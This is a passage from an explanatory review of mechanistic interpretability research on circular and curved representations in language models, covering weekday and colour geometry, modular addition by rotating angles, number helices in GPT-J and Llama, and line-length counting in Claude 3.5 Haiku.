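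The choice of spline is another limitation. A different curve between two days might pass through less sensitive regions. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the distance from the centre, and the spokes remained. But their map covers only a two-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a path outside it could be smoother. The experiments on time and uncertainty depend much less on sensitivity and are the stronger reason to doubt that the arcs mean anything.

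### What colour would have to show

Weekdays are discrete, so they may be especially likely to form separate states. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Colours have real shades between them, and researchers can collect activations for as many as they need. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, used about 900 prompts that each contained a hex code, a six-digit code for an exact shade.

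With this many shades, one could fit a curve to half of them and check whether the others fall on it in the right order. The next step could be to steer an early layer to a shade left out of the fit and compare the output with the model's output for that shade's own prompt. Moving the activation the same distance off the curve should produce a worse match.

Sensitivity would also be easier to interpret. To steer along their curves, Bhalla and colleagues divided the values into 5 to 10 bins and moved between the averages of neighbouring bins. If sensitivity has minima at those averages, and the minima move when the researcher shifts the bin edges, they come from the fitted path. Minima that stay at red, green and blue would suggest that the model sorts colours into named categories. A continuous representation should have neither kind of minimum, although its sensitivity need not be perfectly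 even.

Models that process images provide some of this evidence. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a closed curve of hues on which the shades people call green lie close together. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) uses 11 images that change gradually from yellow through orange to red, and finds in-between representations for the in-between images. Both results meet the requirement that real inputs fill the gaps. But pixels already vary continuously, so a smooth path near the input may be weak evidence of what the language model does with color later.

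Colour is less straightforward in text. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared distances between colour descriptions in several models with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space that approximates how different two colours look to people. Agreement was only about 0 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect, and it peaked in the early to middle layers and fell towards the output. A simple classifier could still identify colours with up to 96.7% accuracy. The low agreement doesn't rule out a continuous but distorted representation, but accurate classification isn't evidence for one, since seven separate weekdays are easy to classify too.

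Steering tests also need a strict definition of success. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) samples points along a fitted spline, including points between days, and checks whether the model then writes about the concept. Steering with such curves did about as well as the best other methods. But for weekdays, a text that mentions any day can count as relevant, so a point between Tuesday and Wednesday can succeed without having an intermediate meaning.

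Wurgaft and colleagues come closer to the right kind of test with a small network trained to predict the next frame of a video game in which a car climbs out of a valley. The car's position is continuous, and they averaged activations over many narrow ranges of position. When they moved along the curve through these averages, the predicted pictures showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. When they moved in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances in activations and distances in outputs, but they calculated those outputs from the activations' own distances to the averages, so some agreement was inevitable. The pictures are better evidence because the network generated them, and they show the car at positions between the two endpoints.

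## Curved structures that models do compute with

A model may not compute with a curve even if every point on it has a meaning. The evidence that it does is much stronger when researchers can identify the operation the model performs on the curve, find the weights that perform it, and predict the resulting errors. Nobody has done all three for the weekday circle, but researchers have come close for some other structures.

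### Adding numbers by adding angles

The clearest case comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a very small, single-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Because the task treats all pairs alike, the network had essentially no co-occurrence statistics from which it could have learned a circle.

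To see how a circle can add, take a clock face on which the number n has an angle of 30n degrees. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. The "clock" algorithm does this with the same formula for cos(a + b) that a model would need to turn a weekday around its circle, together with

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

For 8 + 6, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees. The formulas give the point (0.50, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This is correct, since 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The network then gives each possible answer, at angle c, a score of cos(a + b − c), which is highest when c matches the sum.

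The network uses five such circles. On circle k, the number n has an angle of 360kn/113 degrees, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. A single circle would hardly separate the answers, because the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

The numbers are not in counting order on these circles. On the first circle, 0 sits between 8 and 105. A test for counting order, like the calendar-order test that the weekdays passed, would miss a circle that this network depends on.

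Nanda and colleagues found the circles in the weights as well as in the activations. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 answers consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. Along the ten corresponding directions, the neurons' activity closely followed cos(a + b) and sin(a + b). Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss (its prediction error), and removing them made the network do worse than guessing. The improvement is particularly convincing because discarding everything else should do some harm if the network also relies on other structure.

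The paper's title refers to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to solve new examples long after it has memorised the training examples. Removing the key frequencies began to hurt performance on the training examples well before the network could solve new ones. An intervention can therefore show that a network has started to use a structure before its test scores improve.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task. Finding numbers arranged in a circle therefore does not identify the algorithm, even in a network this small.

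An analysis can also miss a circle that a model computes with if it puts the inputs in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, whose embeddings had seemed to contain every frequency. Reordering the numbers as powers of a single number made the frequency pattern simple. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, which a network can do by adding angles on a circle.

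### Circles from labels and circles from values

Prieto and colleagues use modular addition to distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether a discrete property holds, such as whether a token is the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A *value-coding* feature is a real number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that a linear readout can recover. The month circle in their autoencoder consists of presence-coding features whose directions overlap because the months are correlated. Value-coding features can form a circle or a map without these correlations, because the network's task requires the numbers.

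Their second example is a network that learned the relative positions of the 1,000 largest cities in the United States, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. They located the directions for latitude and longitude in this network, and the directions for the sines and cosines in the modular addition example. They then either kept only those directions or removed only those directions.

| What the network kept | Accuracy, modular addition | Accuracy, map |
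|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97.94% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.99% | 93.16% |
| Everything except that subspace | 3.11% | 22.43% |

The value-coding subspace took up less than a tenth of the dimensions. Removing it left accuracy on the map task close to the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common quadrants. The modest losses in the middle row suggest that the chosen directions leave out something the networks use, since Nanda and colleagues' network improved when they kept only the key frequencies.

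The definitions separate the two kinds of feature less cleanly than the ablations might suggest. If a model has seven perpendicular weekday directions, a linear readout can recover any numbers assigned to the days, including the cosines of their angles. A probe fitted to some of the cities also placed the others accurately on the map, with an R² of 0.98. This is better evidence for value coding, because separate, unrelated labels would not allow it.

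The map is also an example of a shape that a network uses even though it can probably be reduced to latitude and longitude. Modular addition, by contrast, needs both coordinates of each circle together, because each coordinate of the sum depends on the sine and cosine of both inputs.

### The number helix

Large language models also have circles for numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether three of them use these circles for ordinary sums. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation on a number a as

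h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. A single circle combined with the linear term a would give an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar waves in six models from three families, for numbers in natural text.

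To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation on that number with the activation the helix predicts for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer, as a percentage of the effect of copying the whole activation. Each method's figures come from the layer where it worked best.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
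|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did clearly better than the principal components. This is a strong result because no nine-dimensional fit can capture more of the variance than PCA does. The helix must therefore be better at picking out the variation that matters for the sum. On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than PCA, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number.

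The controls are also much more informative for numbers than they could be for weekdays. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, patching with it had no useful effect. On average, nine functions can explain less than 10% of the variation among 100 numbers in random order, while the five-component weekday probe fits a typical order of the days well. The helix also beat PCA when they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested patching on the other 20%.

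Circles are a more complicated way to represent numbers than a straight line, but they help with addition because a small error in an angle is much less likely to change the last digit than a small error in position along a line. A line fitted to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, yet adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100. The model itself was right more than 80% of the time.

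Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotating, as the small networks do. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The inputs to the most important neurons, about 1% of the total, rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. When the researchers replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the accuracy it had with the real inputs to the same neurons.

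GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high. Numbers that differ by ten have the same position on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, and are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 100. If the four circles are weighted equally, the right answer scores 4, an answer ten away scores 3.81 and an answer one away scores 1.12.

A model that failed to carry a ten would also give answers that are ten too low, but these mistakes should then be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, and they were not. The explanation came after the mistakes were seen, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, although the obvious alternative was tested and rejected.

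However, they could not isolate the step that turns the two helices into a third. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but other methods could produce the same result. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama 3.1's behaviour than of GPT-J's. This may be related to the difficulty Feucht and colleagues had steering date arithmetic in Llama 3.1 with number circles at their natural size.

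### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a large language model computing with curved structures. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts when a line will end in documents with a maximum line width. The model has to do this even though it receives text as tokens rather than characters. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model has to start a new line.

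When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still read the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model keeps the count along a single direction. Ten latents from a relative of the SAE covered the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, unlike the toy SAEs that kept adding latents around a circle.

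The curve's ripples are weak evidence on their own, because PCA also produces such ripples from word co-occurrence and even from a random walk. How the attention heads use the curve is more informative. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and it copies most from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. The current token carries the character count, and the token for the last line break carries the line width.

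Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. As a simplified example, suppose counts and widths both lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. Rotating the counts by 10 degrees lines up a count of 45 with a width of 50, and a count of 75 with a width of 80. A head can therefore use the same rotation to detect that a line of any width is about to end. If counts and widths lay on straight lines instead, their dot product would grow with the product of the two numbers and have no peak at a particular difference.

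In the model's ordinary activations, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After passing through the weights of one of these heads, the best-matching pairs had a similarity close to 1, and in these pairs the width was slightly larger than the count. The weights of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads that turn the curve by different amounts. After finding the first one, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there were others, since one head could not produce the curved output they had observed. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary largely separates words that fit from words that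 don't.

The interventions support this account. Removing the character-count subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, in three early layers and only within the six dimensions. This changed whether the model started a new line. They had found the subspace with PCA rather than by searching for a large effect on the answer, so a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation than it would be for a learned direction.

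They also disrupted the model's prediction of a new line by inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt. Some of the heads involved in counting normally link one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they can also link a line break to the marker "@@". The inserted marker drew attention away from the line breaks. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive strings were mostly related to code and also tended to draw more attention from these heads.

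This error shows that the researchers had found the right heads, but it is weak evidence about the curve. A model that counted along a straight line would make the same mistake if it started from the wrong place. A more specific test would be to switch off all but one of the heads that detect the end of the line of text and check whether the model confuses 5 remaining characters with 17.

Gurnee and colleagues also don't explain how the model works out the line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

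### What a plotted circle lacks

If a model uses an operation such as a rotation, the same operation should work on many inputs. A head that shifts every count by the same amount should work for lines of both 60 and 120 characters, while a lookup table would need a separate entry for each combination of count and line length. The experiments that moved weekdays around their circle can't show which of the two a model uses.

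Examining a model's weights helps to rule out misleading patching results. A patch can act through a pathway that real text never activates, but the output matrix in the modular-addition network uses the circles on every input. The model's mistakes are also useful evidence because the researchers didn't fit the shape to them. Even so, several mechanisms may explain the same mistake, as with Mistral's tendency to answer one day too early.

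Attention weights that strongly distort a curved structure do not necessarily perform an orderly calculation with it. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar structures in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, using tasks such as tracking how far a line of code is indented. They measured how much each attention head's query weights changed the distances between the average activations for different values. In Qwen3, the highest scores were 0.80 for indentation and 0.72 for the size of numbers, where 0 means the distances keep their pattern. But the heads with high scores kept the values roughly in order only for indentation. For the size of numbers, the correlation with the correct order was at most 0.23.

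Bassi and Tomar also swapped the contents of the three leading directions between tokens with different values. In Qwen3, this lowered a probe's accuracy on indentation from 90% to 38%, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. They acknowledge that this shows where the information is concentrated but not whether the model's output depends on it. Both experiments by Gurnee and colleagues measured the model's own predictions, so they are much stronger evidence that a model uses such a structure.

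Other work has begun to test the line-length result in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* describes SAE latents in open models that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small network as it learns to break lines of a fixed width. Removing the subspace for the character count had no effect early in training but began to have one as the curve formed.

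### Where these shapes come from

A model can compute with a shape that it learned from word statistics. Number circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, so finding them in a model doesn't show that it uses them to add. But GPT-J and Llama 3.1 do seem to use circles with these periods to add numbers.

The task can also create the circles. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models read and wrote them in blocks of three, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every run, and a probe could read the remainders for those periods almost perfectly. When they used base 15 instead of base 10, the probes worked for 3, 5 and 15.

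The probes performed near chance when sums were below 1,000 and every number was a single token. One model in this setting still learned to add pairs of numbers it had not seen, so addition does not require those particular circles.

The line-length curve is harder to trace to a single origin. No word in the text stands for "42 characters so far", so the curve can't come directly from how often such words occur together. But the model learned to count because line breaks follow a pattern in its training text, and that pattern is also a statistical regularity.

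Fu and colleagues tested how a model's earlier training affects how it learns addition. They taught addition to the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. The first learned markedly faster, even though both had started with waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, so something besides the waves helped. It may have been the clearer separation of the last digits, but the random replacement also removed everything else that ordinary text teaches about numbers.
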